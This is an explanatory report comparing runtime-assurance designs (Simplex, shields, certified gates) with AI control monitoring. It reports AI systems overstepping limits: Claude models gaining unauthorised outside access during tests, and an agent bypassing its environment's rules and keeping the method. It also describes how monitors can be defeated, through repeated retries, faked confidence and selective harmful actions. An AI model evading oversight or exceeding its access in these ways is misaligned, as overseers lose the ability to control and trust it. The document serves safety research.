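Another of their experiments tested what a network learns when a guard corrects it as it trains to balance a pendulum. In one version, the guard replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one, and the network trained on the replacement. When this network was tested without the guard, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable action. When the network instead trained on its own bad actions, with a large penalty, none did. A network that is never trained on the consequences of its mistakes may need the guard indefinitely.

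Designing a baseline controller and proving that it is safe can be very difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the proof is unnecessary if the decision module checks proposed commands while the system runs. At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command, and the baseline controller proposes a sequence that starts with that command and ends with something the system can safely do forever, such as flying in circles that do not intersect. The decision module predicts where the sequence would lead. If the sequence is safe throughout, the module stores it and executes the first command. If the sequence is unsafe, or if checking takes too long, the module continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

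The proof is again by induction. The system starts with a safe sequence in storage, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe sequence, so there is always one available. Both controllers can be wrong as often as they like. (A decision module that rejected every proposal would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that a good enough advanced controller keeps full control, provided the other two components are optimal.)

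Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 aircraft. The advanced controller sent all the aircraft straight across a circle, so that they would collide in the middle. The baseline controller used neural networks from a collision avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, with the minimum separation set at 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone were again unsafe, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

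Half a foot is a small margin, but the decision module intervenes only when it has to. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe and kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, but with much larger detours. The small margin makes the result very sensitive to errors in the simulation, and the proof assumes an accurate model is available. When the model or the sensor readings are uncertain, the decision module has to calculate every state that might result. Mehmood and colleagues did this in about two milliseconds for seven simple robots, but the aircraft tests used ordinary simulation.

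A guard can also block individual actions without taking over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The shield can go before the learner and supply a list of safe actions to choose from, or go after it and replace only unsafe actions. A shield placed after the learner works even if the learner has no information about the shield.

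One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. While the valve is open, between one and two litres flow in per second. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. If it opened when the tank held 94 litres, six more could flow in before it could close again, and none might flow out, so the tank could fill completely. The shield therefore does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres.

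Alshiekh and colleagues calculate such limits automatically by treating the problem as a game between the shield and the environment. For the tank, the game has 602 states. An algorithm finds the states from which the shield can keep the tank safe whatever the environment does. The shield then allows every action that is certain to lead to another such state and blocks the rest. The proof covers any learner, but only environments that match the model. If water ever flowed in at three litres a second, the tank could overflow without contradicting the proof. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews several ways of combining shields with learning, and their drawbacks.

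### A guarantee that holds whatever the guarded component does

In all these designs, engineers hope to replace the guarded component without repeating the safety argument. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is possible. They call the guarded component a generator because it generates proposals for a gate to accept or reject. A neural network or language model can easily generate many proposals for the same decision, which can defeat a gate that seems reliable.

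Suppose a gate wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals, and a generator that produces only bad ones tries again after each rejection. If the gate's errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one of $k$ bad proposals is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k ,$$

which is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50. The generator does not have to be malicious for this to happen. People routinely have a model try again after a rejection, or produce many candidates and keep one that passes. The resampling that Ben-Levi and colleagues list among the responses to a suspicious action is also a form of retrying, so an error rate measured on single actions may understate the risk there as well.

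The errors may not be independent, and the result depends heavily on how they overlap:

| Bad proposals tried | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

Engineers who do not know which column applies have to assume the last one. They could compensate by making the gate stricter. An error rate of 0.1% per proposal keeps the total for 50 tries at or below 5% in every column, but only if something limits the generator to 50 tries.

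Wan and colleagues instead recommend a gate that, before each decision, determines a certified set of all the actions it would allow. They call an action viable if it keeps the system within its safety rule and leaves the fallback usable, much like a recoverable action in Simplex. The important quantity is the probability that the certified set contains any action that is not viable. In the example with 50 bad proposals and independent errors, this probability is 92%, even though the gate has only a 5% chance of accepting each bad proposal.

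Their guarantee also requires a no-bypass rule, under which the generator can act only through the gate. The system carries out the generator's proposal if it is in the certified set, and otherwise the fallback takes over. If the generator could sometimes get around the gate, the overall risk would depend on what it did then, and nothing would limit that. The bank angle protection on the Boeing 777, by contrast, deliberately allows a bypass. Bartley explains that it makes the control wheel harder to turn when the aircraft is banking too far, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can override it. This makes sense if the pilot is the trusted party.

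A generator can bypass the gate without a second route to the controls if it can influence whether the gate checks its actions. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that skips its check when the generator reports high confidence. A generator that always reported maximum confidence would never be checked. Information from the generator is harmless if it can only shrink the set of actions the gate certifies. For example, the gate could consider only actions that the generator suggests and certify them by its own standards.

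The last requirement is a certificate for the fallback, which engineers establish at design time. It states that the system will stay safe if every proposal it carries out is viable and the fallback takes over only while all earlier certified sets have been free of bad actions. Let $\eta$ be an upper limit on the probability that this certificate fails, whatever the generator does. Let $\bar\alpha_t$ be an upper limit on the probability that the certified set at step $t$ contains a bad action, given everything the gate could observe beforehand. Then, over $T$ steps,

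$$\Pr[\text{safety violation}]\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\alpha_t+\eta .$$

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, each with a risk of at most one in a million, and its certificate has a risk of at most one in 10,000. The total risk is then at most 0.11%. With a risk of 5% per decision, the bound would reach 100% after 20 decisions and be useless.

The proof has two parts. First, if the system carries out a bad proposal, the no-bypass rule implies that the proposal was in the certified set, so the set contained a bad action. Second, the worst possible generator has access to the set and the true state of the system, and proposes a bad action whenever the set contains one. The probability that the system carries out a bad proposal from this generator is therefore exactly the probability that the set contains a bad action. No gate can guarantee a lower risk than this without assuming something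 about the generator.

For the second part, suppose that none of the certified sets contains a bad action and the certificate holds. At every step, the system then either carries out a viable proposal or switches to a fallback that the certificate covers, so it stays safe. A violation therefore requires a bad action in a certified set or a failure of the certificate, and the probability of at least one such failure is at most the sum of their probabilities. This argument doesn't depend on how the generator works, so the bound stays the same even if engineers retrain the generator or replace it mid-run with one that is actively trying to cause harm. A worse generator only leads to more rejections and more time in the fallback.

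Clean certified sets are necessary and sufficient for a limit on bad proposals that applies to every generator. Together with the certificate, they are also sufficient for safety, but they are not necessary for it, because an action that the engineers could not certify may still be harmless.

Wan and colleagues advise that the gate estimate which states the system might be in and calculate which actions would be viable in all of them, rather than test individual proposals statistically. If the calculation is exact, the only remaining risks are that the certificate fails or that the true state lies outside the estimate, which depends on what the gate can observe. Sha's sorting check works by exact calculation. It would reject every wrong list from ComplexFastSort, however many it submitted, because the check has no error rate for repeated attempts to exploit.

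The original Simplex architecture and shielding are both special cases of the theorem. Simplex has one proposal per step, a full view of the state and an exact switching rule, so the bound reduces to $\eta$. The theorem covers only a single gate that every action must pass, so a system with separate gates for different channels would need a new calculation.

### Which properties have a cheap and sound check?

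The theorem sets no limit on how much more complex the generator may be than its gate, because all the conditions concern the gate, the fallback and the connections between them. The generator may even have more information than the gate about the state of the system. But the gate needs a check on the safety property that is fast enough to run in time and sound, meaning that anything that passes is safe.

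Checks like this exist for the order of a list, the distance between aircraft and the level of a water tank, at least when the model behind the check is right. Other properties are much harder to define. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models. The layer is meant to separate capability from authority by letting the model propose anything but affect the physical system only while a monitor confirms that the safety conditions hold. A shield would block or modify the action if the problem were local, and a verified controller would take over if it were more serious.

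Zheng and colleagues identify writing specifications as a bottleneck. An instruction such as "select a safe landing site" is clear enough for a pilot, but a monitor needs an exact condition that covers the surroundings, the uncertainty in the readings and the state of the aircraft. They suggest that AI models could help draft such conditions. Engineers would still have to check the drafts, since a formula can be valid logic and still leave out an important exception.

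Researchers have only begun to apply these ideas to language models that work with text and software. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that give advice in industrial plants, borrows the separation principle. The model proposes an action and an independent evaluator decides whether it is admissible, but the benchmark lacks the formal guarantees of verified runtime assurance. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such safety methods to language-model agents as an open problem, because the failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

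If a model writes software, a gate can check exactly, and with little computation, that the model changes files in only one folder. If there were no way around the gate, this restriction would hold however capable the model was. It is harder to check whether the code in that folder contains a well-hidden flaw, because no short program can determine this for code in general.

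## How closely does AI monitoring match the self-adaptive design?

AI developers rely on a trusted monitor's judgement when no exact check exists, as with a well-hidden flaw in code. The roles in this arrangement match those in the self-adaptive design less closely than they appear to on a diagram.

| | Managing system | Trusted monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Readings from probes that engineers built for it, such as battery charge or packet loss | The model's actions and their results, and often its written reasoning |
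| What it has to go on | An explicit model of the managed system and its surroundings, which engineers can inspect | The task, the developer's instructions and whatever it picked up in training |
| What it may do | Change settings, swap components or switch to a fallback | Mostly flag, delay or refuse an action |
| Who sets its goals | Engineers, as measurable limits and quantities to minimise | The developer, as a description of what counts as harmful, plus a threshold that depends on reviewers' time |
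| What opposes it | Faults, disturbances and changing conditions | Possibly the monitored model |

### An AI agent inside a MAPE-K loop

In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) deliberately combines the two designs by treating an AI agent as the managed system in a MAPE-K loop. The loop adapts the agent's authority, meaning what the agent may do next, under a policy that Zabolotnii calls a runtime assurance contract. A record of evidence is part of the shared knowledge, a set of gates does the analysis, and a transition policy does the planning. The transition policy can let the agent continue the task, gather more evidence, repeat a step or hand it to another component. It can also refer the decision to a person, hold everything in a safe state, release the action or stop.

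In Zabolotnii's example, an agent is preparing a medication order. The patient's medication list is out of date, so one gate fails and the agent has to fetch a current list. Another gate then requires a clinician with the right credentials who can respond before a deadline. If the clinicians' queue is too long, the order waits or the agent stops, but the order never goes through by default. An approval covers only the version the clinician reviewed, so it lapses if the list or the order changes before release.

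If $\delta$ is the step that the policy has selected, the rule for releasing an action is

$$\text{Permit}=1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta=\text{act}\ \text{ and }\ g=1\ \text{ for every mandatory gate } g .$$

Each gate returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure or a third value for "unknown", and a single failure or unknown blocks the action. An alternative is to add up weighted risk scores and block the action if the total is too high. Zabolotnii found this method in a software vendor's introductory example, which quarantines a message if its total reaches 0.6. Requests for login details have a weight of 0.45, so a message that is 85% likely to be making one, but raises no other concern, scores only $0.45\times 0.85\approx 0.38$. It gets through because low scores on the other risks offset the serious one.

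A trusted monitor would not serve as the managing system in this design. Zabolotnii treats any learned component's verdict as evidence. A bad score can reduce the agent's authority, for example by sending the order to a clinician, but a good score cannot authorise an action. If it could, nothing in the system would fail safely when the learned component was wrong.

Ben-Levi and colleagues make the same division in their formal description of monitoring, where the monitor only produces a score and a fixed threshold determines what happens next. A trusted monitor therefore covers the monitoring step of MAPE-K and part of the analysis step. The surrounding protocol and the people who review the monitor's flags handle planning and execution. The contract is still a proposal, and Zabolotnii has tried it only on constructed cases.

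### Adjusting a system and stopping it

The managing system in Leuven could choose among 216 configurations in every cycle, but an AI monitor has no comparable set of options. Nobody knows how to reduce a language model's tendency to cause harm by a known amount during a task, so the monitor responds to the action instead of changing the model. The closest equivalent to reconfiguration is to give the step to a weaker model or to withdraw some of the agent's permissions, as Zabolotnii's loop can.

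Refusing is most of what a monitor can do, so its value depends on whether refusing is safe. It usually is when a coding agent is about to edit a file, but it may not be when an agent is halfway through moving a company's database, just as a drone cannot simply stop in the air. Zabolotnii warns that blocking whenever there is doubt can itself do harm, through delayed medical care, denied services or downtime. Pausing to ask someone works only if the task can wait, so designers of AI monitoring need a fallback as much as designers of flight controllers do.

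Developers do reconfigure their models, but people do most of the work, and it takes much longer than a managing system's cycle. For example, when OpenAI responded to unwanted behaviour by its long-running model, it in effect carried out a full MAPE-K loop, largely by hand.

A model that developers retrain against a monitor's flags may learn to avoid the flags while keeping the flagged behaviour, a risk that does not arise when retuning a water heater. OpenAI treats it as a separate problem to monitor agents without encouraging them to hide things.

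### Measurable goals and judgements of harm

Any two engineers who count the packets will agree on whether the Leuven network kept its average packet loss below 10%. Harmfulness can't be measured this way, though developers can sometimes find a measurable question that narrows the search for harmful behavior.

Anthropic did this after discovering that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those, because an internet address in a transcript does not show whether the model misused its access. The search found the four incidents that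 Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.

The lack of a measurable goal also makes it hard to grade the monitor. Engineers can check whether a network's packet loss stayed within its limit, but there is no similar limit for checking a monitor's verdicts. When there are too many verdicts for people to judge, another model provides the labels used to grade them.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method for detecting misuse. The method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that both overlooked would not count as a miss.

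The method also removes the separation between the monitor and the model it monitors. After each response, a short added instruction has Claude assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation, and it improves as the model does. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

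This arrangement makes sense because the monitoring is meant to catch users. In AI control, it is meant to catch the model, and a developer could not rely on the model's assessment of itself. A separate monitor is therefore worth the extra resources mainly when the developer doubts the model.

### Faults, opponents and cases in between

If the managing system in Leuven had poor data about a link, that did not make radio interference on the link more likely. In AI control, however, a model might choose its harmful actions based on what the monitor can detect, which changes what a measured error rate means.

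Take a monitor that misses 5 of 20 harmful actions in a test. If something like a random fault produces the harmful actions, and the test resembled normal use, 25% is a reasonable forecast of the miss rate. A model that could tell which actions the monitor would miss could take only those, and the miss rate would approach 100% without any change to the monitor. (Whether a model could tell depends partly on the capability gap, the difference in general ability between the model and its monitor.)

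The incidents of summer 2026 fit neither description very well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model can have these problems without planning to defeat a monitor, but it also differs from radio interference because it keeps trying to get past whatever blocks its goal. Zabolotnii cites a reported case in which an agent bypassed its environment's rules, despite an instruction not to, and kept the method for reuse.

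A protocol that can contain a model working against it should also be able to contain an overeager one. But a monitor's good record against overeager models is weak evidence of how well it would catch a model that hides its behaviour, because most of the behaviour in that record was behaviour no model was trying to hide.

### Two meanings of "trusted"

In self-adaptive software and runtime assurance, engineers generally trust a component to do a specified job because they have verified it, by proof where possible and otherwise by testing, as with Weyns and Iftikhar's virtual machine.

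In AI control, a model is "trusted" if its developer has good evidence that it is not secretly working against them. A model may be trusted because it is weak. If it fails at deception even when testers ask it to deceive, it is unlikely to be deceiving its developer successfully. Testing and experience may also show that a model capable of deception is not inclined to deceive.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence, but applies them to the company's most capable models, not specifically to monitors. The argument from weakness is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The argument from testing is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, how it trained these models, and its assessment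 of their alignment.

Anthropic also acknowledges that its models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, that these capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks. The last possibility matters most for the argument from testing, because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which people search for bad behaviour.

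These are probability judgements, with no equivalent of the proof that the Leuven loop never deadlocks. Researchers have proposed a structure for a safety case based on AI control, and developers are applying control techniques to running agents. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that no one has yet demonstrated such a safety case.

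Even very strong evidence that a monitor is loyal would not show that it monitors well. Nobody could suspect a monitor of conspiring with the monitored model if it ignored the transcript and returned a random number as its suspicion score. But if the developer set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless trajectories, this monitor would also flag only 1% of harmful ones, because its scores are unrelated to harm. In Ben-Levi and colleagues' notation, it catches a share $\alpha$ of harmful trajectories, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate the developer has accepted. A real monitor has to catch a larger share than that, and only a test on known harmful actions can show how much larger.

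The problem is smaller with verified components, because the same proof covers both honesty and competence. If engineers prove that a checker rejects every out-of-order list, they know it won't let one through, whether by mistake or on purpose. No comparable proof exists for a language model that reads transcripts.

The two qualities can even conflict. The argument from weakness is most convincing for a small, limited model, which may be unable to understand what a stronger model is doing. A more capable monitor will probably catch more, but its developer then has to rely on the argument from testing.

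### What developers monitor by default in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of how they monitor their own models. OpenAI's system has changed quickly. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the March 2026 version, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's own reasoning models, to review internal coding agents' reasoning and tool use after the fact.

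By September the monitoring was much broader. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors for misalignment by default whenever Astra uses tools, such as to run code or browse the web, for both its own staff and outside customers. OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring external use takes significant computing power. For internal use, the monitor receives the full trajectory, including the model's written reasoning, and alerts people who can stop the work. The default doesn't cover answers that involve no tools, presumably because a model that only writes text has fewer ways to cause harm directly.

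OpenAI also controls internal access to Astra as a whole. The model had to pass alignment tests before any internal use, and OpenAI then restricted access for a period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI paused any work with Astra models that did not yet meet the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the controls on internal use of the GPT-6.2 models, which followed in November, were again similar to those on external use.

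OpenAI regards alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. Monitoring also helps it find things to fix in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds sandboxes and safeguards that block actions. A sandbox is an isolated environment that a model should not be able to reach out of. It resembles the gates of runtime assurance more closely than a monitor does, because its boundary does not depend on a judgement about what the model is doing. However, engineers must set up the boundary correctly. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the open internet.

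OpenAI said in October that it tests its layered monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the system. The most important measure of a layered system is the share of harmful trajectories that reach a person who can act on them. If each of the four automated layers passes on 90% of the harmful trajectories it receives, only $0.9^4\approx 66\%$ reach a person, even though every layer looks good when tested alone. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report finding gaps during three weeks of testing the system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI had finished changing it.

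Anthropic's *Risk Report* divides the company's safeguards for internal use into asynchronous monitoring, which happens after the event, and blocking interventions. Asynchronous monitoring includes automated review of transcripts from internal use, training and evaluations. Blocking interventions include sandboxes, protection for model files, reviews of proposed code changes and classifiers that can stop an action. At the end of August, Anthropic announced improvements to its containment and monitoring in response to the summer's incidents.

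Monitoring after the event can detect incidents months late. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. It had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, but the agent missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered that set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found the fourth incident in it, dating from January. The managing system in Leuven, by comparison, took a new set of readings every 9.5 minutes.

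## What is lost when the monitor is itself learned?

Engineers can verify a Simplex decision module because someone has written down exactly what it must do. The rover's module must hand over control whenever the next action would leave the recoverable region, and a proof can cover every state in the model, including states nobody thought to test. A learned monitor has no such rule. Its developer can describe the goal, such as flagging sabotage, but that description doesn't determine which of two similar transcripts should get the higher score, so it isn't exact enough to prove the monitor correct.

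A learned monitor also has no known limits beyond which people should stop relying on it. The proof for the water tank holds as long as no more than two litres flow in per second, which an engineer can measure. No instrument shows whether a transcript is of a kind that a learned monitor handles well. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety-case templates for the British consultancy Adelard, discuss a partial substitute, which is to train a neural network to give a confidence value with each answer. This value can reveal when conditions differ from those in training. But it isn't a probability, so engineers have to test how low is too low, and repeat the tests whenever they change the network.

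The lack of a specification matters even for simple tasks. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine language-model monitors on detecting data leaks in constructed records. In the easiest version, a 20-line program classified every record correctly, while the monitors averaged 60.9% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A developer should use such a program where one exists, but developers mostly want learned monitors for cases where nobody can write one. The evidence that a monitor works in those cases is an error rate measured on a sample.

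### How much a clean test result supports

Suppose testers give a monitor $n$ harmful actions and it catches them all. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually rule out any $p$ that would make the result less than 5% likely. The highest miss rate that remains is given by

$$(1-p)^n=0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

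because $\ln 0.05\approx -3$. A perfect score on 300 tests therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most about 1%. Each further factor of ten takes ten times as many tests, and a single miss raises the number by more than half.

| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
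| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 470,000 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to public tests of whether models produce harmful output. The largest of the eight test sets it reviews has 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect result is compatible with a harm rate as high as 0.14%. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure, and a monitor that misses one harmful action in 1,000 has the same chance of catching every one in a test of 520 harmful actions.

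The tests also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange when testers invent the harmful actions. If 300 tests are variations on ten attacks, and the monitor catches either all or none of the variations of each attack, the developer has only ten independent results. A perfect score then rules out only miss rates above 26%.

False alarm rates are much easier to measure, because harmless actions are plentiful. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares methods that use a sample to set a monitor's threshold, so that the false alarm rate stays below a chosen limit with high confidence. In tests on two models solving mathematics problems, most of the methods kept to the limit, but one exceeded it with one of the models. However, a limit on false alarms does not guarantee how many wrong solutions the monitor will catch.

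### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Engineers who build flight controls met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once every ten billion hours, so engineers would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 at once. One failure is also too few for a reliable estimate. A test with acceptable error levels would need three, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

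Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still take too long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs in its first version and on less than 0.1% in its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after about 17 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at 1,000 times the normal speed. Having several versions of the program vote wouldn't avoid the problem, because engineers would need just as much testing to show that the versions rarely fail together.

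This argument rules out only very strong claims. A developer can still measure whether a monitor misses 5% or 20% of the attacks in a test set. Whether 5% is good enough depends on how much damage one miss can do and how many attempts the model gets. The risk grows with each attempt, as it does with repeated proposals to a gate. At a miss rate of 1%, a model that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. If the developer withdraws the model after the first catch, the chance falls to 1%, because the model succeeds only if the monitor misses its first attempt. For irreversible harm, even 1% may be far too high, and a developer that needs a miss rate of one in a million would have to test three million independent attacks.

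All of these numbers describe only the kind of case the testers tried. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions, or every failure, in advance. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of the harmful actions that resemble the tests, which make up 90% of the total, and 60% of the other 10%, which are of a kind nobody tested. The overall miss rate is then $0.9\times 1\%+0.1\times 60\%=6.9\%$. More tests of the familiar kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the 60%.

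*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a smaller mismatch in one detector of hijacked agents, meaning agents that an attacker has taken over. At its threshold, the detector should have caught 80% of attacks, but it caught 68% on the test data.

### A million actions, ten of them harmful

In the invented table of misses and false alarms near the start, about one action in 500 was harmful. For a generally well-behaved agent, harm may be far rarer. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor detects 95% of harmful actions with a false alarm rate of 1%. It will catch 9 or 10 of the harmful actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If $\pi$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

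$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{9.5}{9.5+9{,}999.9}\approx 0.1\%.$$

At five minutes per flag, the reviewers would need about 830 hours, or a full working week for 21 people, to find fewer than ten harmful actions. Catching more of the harmful actions would hardly help, since a monitor that caught all ten would still raise the same 10,000 false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

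Real detectors have the same problem even when harm is much more common. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide* scores an attacked trajectory higher than an unattacked one 88% of the time, which is good by a common measure. But when 2% of trajectories are attacked and the threshold is set to catch about 80% of attacks, it raises 12 false alerts for every true one. If attacks fell to 0.1% of trajectories, only about one flag in 250 would be correct. The detector also flags some harmless trajectories that look suspicious more often than ordinary ones.

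Benchmarks hide this because they contain far more misuse than real traffic does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore recommends choosing a false alarm rate reviewers can handle. A team that can review 500 false alarms per million actions needs a rate of 0.05%. Some monitors cannot reach that rate at any threshold. Suppose a monitor scores actions in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and 0.5% of harmless actions get a 10. Even if the developer flags only actions that score 10, the team will have about 5,000 false alarms per million actions.

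Overloaded reviewers can also cancel out the benefit of a more sensitive monitor. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who misses more dangerous actions as the number of flags grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose a monitor flags 95% of harmful actions, but also so many harmless ones that the tired reviewer recognises only 60% of the harmful actions it flags. Together they stop 57% of harmful actions. A less sensitive monitor that flags 80%, with few enough false alarms for the reviewer to recognise 95% of the harmful actions it flags, would raise that to 76%. A developer that measures only the monitor would choose the first arrangement, even though it stops fewer harmful actions. The simulation is no substitute for a study of real reviewers.

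### Language models inside the managing system

Research on self-adaptive systems has run into similar problems since managing systems began using machine learning and, more recently, language models. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work and sets out a research roadmap. It distinguishes between using a language model at design time and using one at runtime. A designer who has a model translate requirements into a formal specification can check the result before anyone relies on it. At runtime, the model may choose an adaptation directly, so a made-up fact can change the system before a person has seen it.

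A model can give different outputs for the same input. The input's format also matters. Some studies that Li and colleagues cite found that models handled the same data better in HTML or XML than in JSON. This makes it hard for an engineer to test the model as a separate module, because a successful test shows only that the model gave a good answer once, to one wording. If the answer is in ordinary language, the engineer also needs a way to grade it.

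A model's explanations are an unreliable guide to whether it is right. Li and colleagues describe 2024 work by Liu and others on language models that look for anomalies in system logs. Six experienced engineers gave the models' explanations an average of 4.42 out of 5 for usefulness and readability, but the models' average score for detecting the anomalies was only 0.41 out of 1. Newer models are much more capable, but a reviewer who reads a monitor's reasons still needs another way to check its verdicts.

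Some researchers have nevertheless given language models most of the managing system's tasks. *POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to plan adaptations and another to study past results and revise the planner's instructions. The second model can also change thresholds. In the paper's example, it lowers the server load that counts as dangerous from 90% to 80%, so that the planner adds a server earlier. In ActivFORMS, engineers would make such a change themselves and verify the loop again before installing it.

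Pandey and colleagues tested their system on a simulated web application, with four different language models as the planner. The system scored higher overall than all six older methods with two of the models, but lower than the best two of those methods with the others. Learning clearly contributed to performance, since removing the model that revises the planner raised late responses from 6% to 18% with one of the planners. However, these results measure average performance in a simulation, and Pandey and colleagues themselves ask what new forms of assurance such reasoning needs.

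### Should a guard contain machine learning?

Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards. Their example is an autonomous vehicle with a learned sensor that recognises objects. They surround the sensor with guards that check the environment, the sensor's internal condition and its output, and add recovery functions such as slowing down or stopping. An environmental guard could be as simple as a light sensor that detects when it is too dark to fly a drone. Engineers need more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, and machine learning could make the guards impossible to verify.

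They call this a reasonable design choice but accept that it has limits. A guard on the vehicle's behaviour works only if engineers can define the safe range, which they often cannot do for complex behaviour. If a guard does contain machine learning, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest either restricting it to algorithms that engineers can verify, or arguing for its reliability instead of its correctness. An argument for reliability depends on the statistics of testing, so it has the limits described above.

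In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) used a learned rule that people can read rather than a deep neural network, which would be hard to verify. Their simulated drone has to stay inside a box of airspace in random wind, and its fallback is to cut the rotors and open a parachute. Without a safeguard, it leaves the box on about a quarter of flights. A program learns when to open the parachute from a large penalty for leaving the box and a smaller one for using the parachute. It scores each option, flying on or opening the parachute, with a weighted sum of a few quantities, mainly distance from the edges, speed and wind, and picks the option with the higher total.

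The learned rule outperformed a hand-written one that opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge. This makes sense because a drone flying towards the edge is in more danger than one flying alongside it at the same distance. But engineers still had to choose the quantities, and although the rule is simple enough to verify, Lazarus and colleagues left a formal analysis of the complete system for future work.

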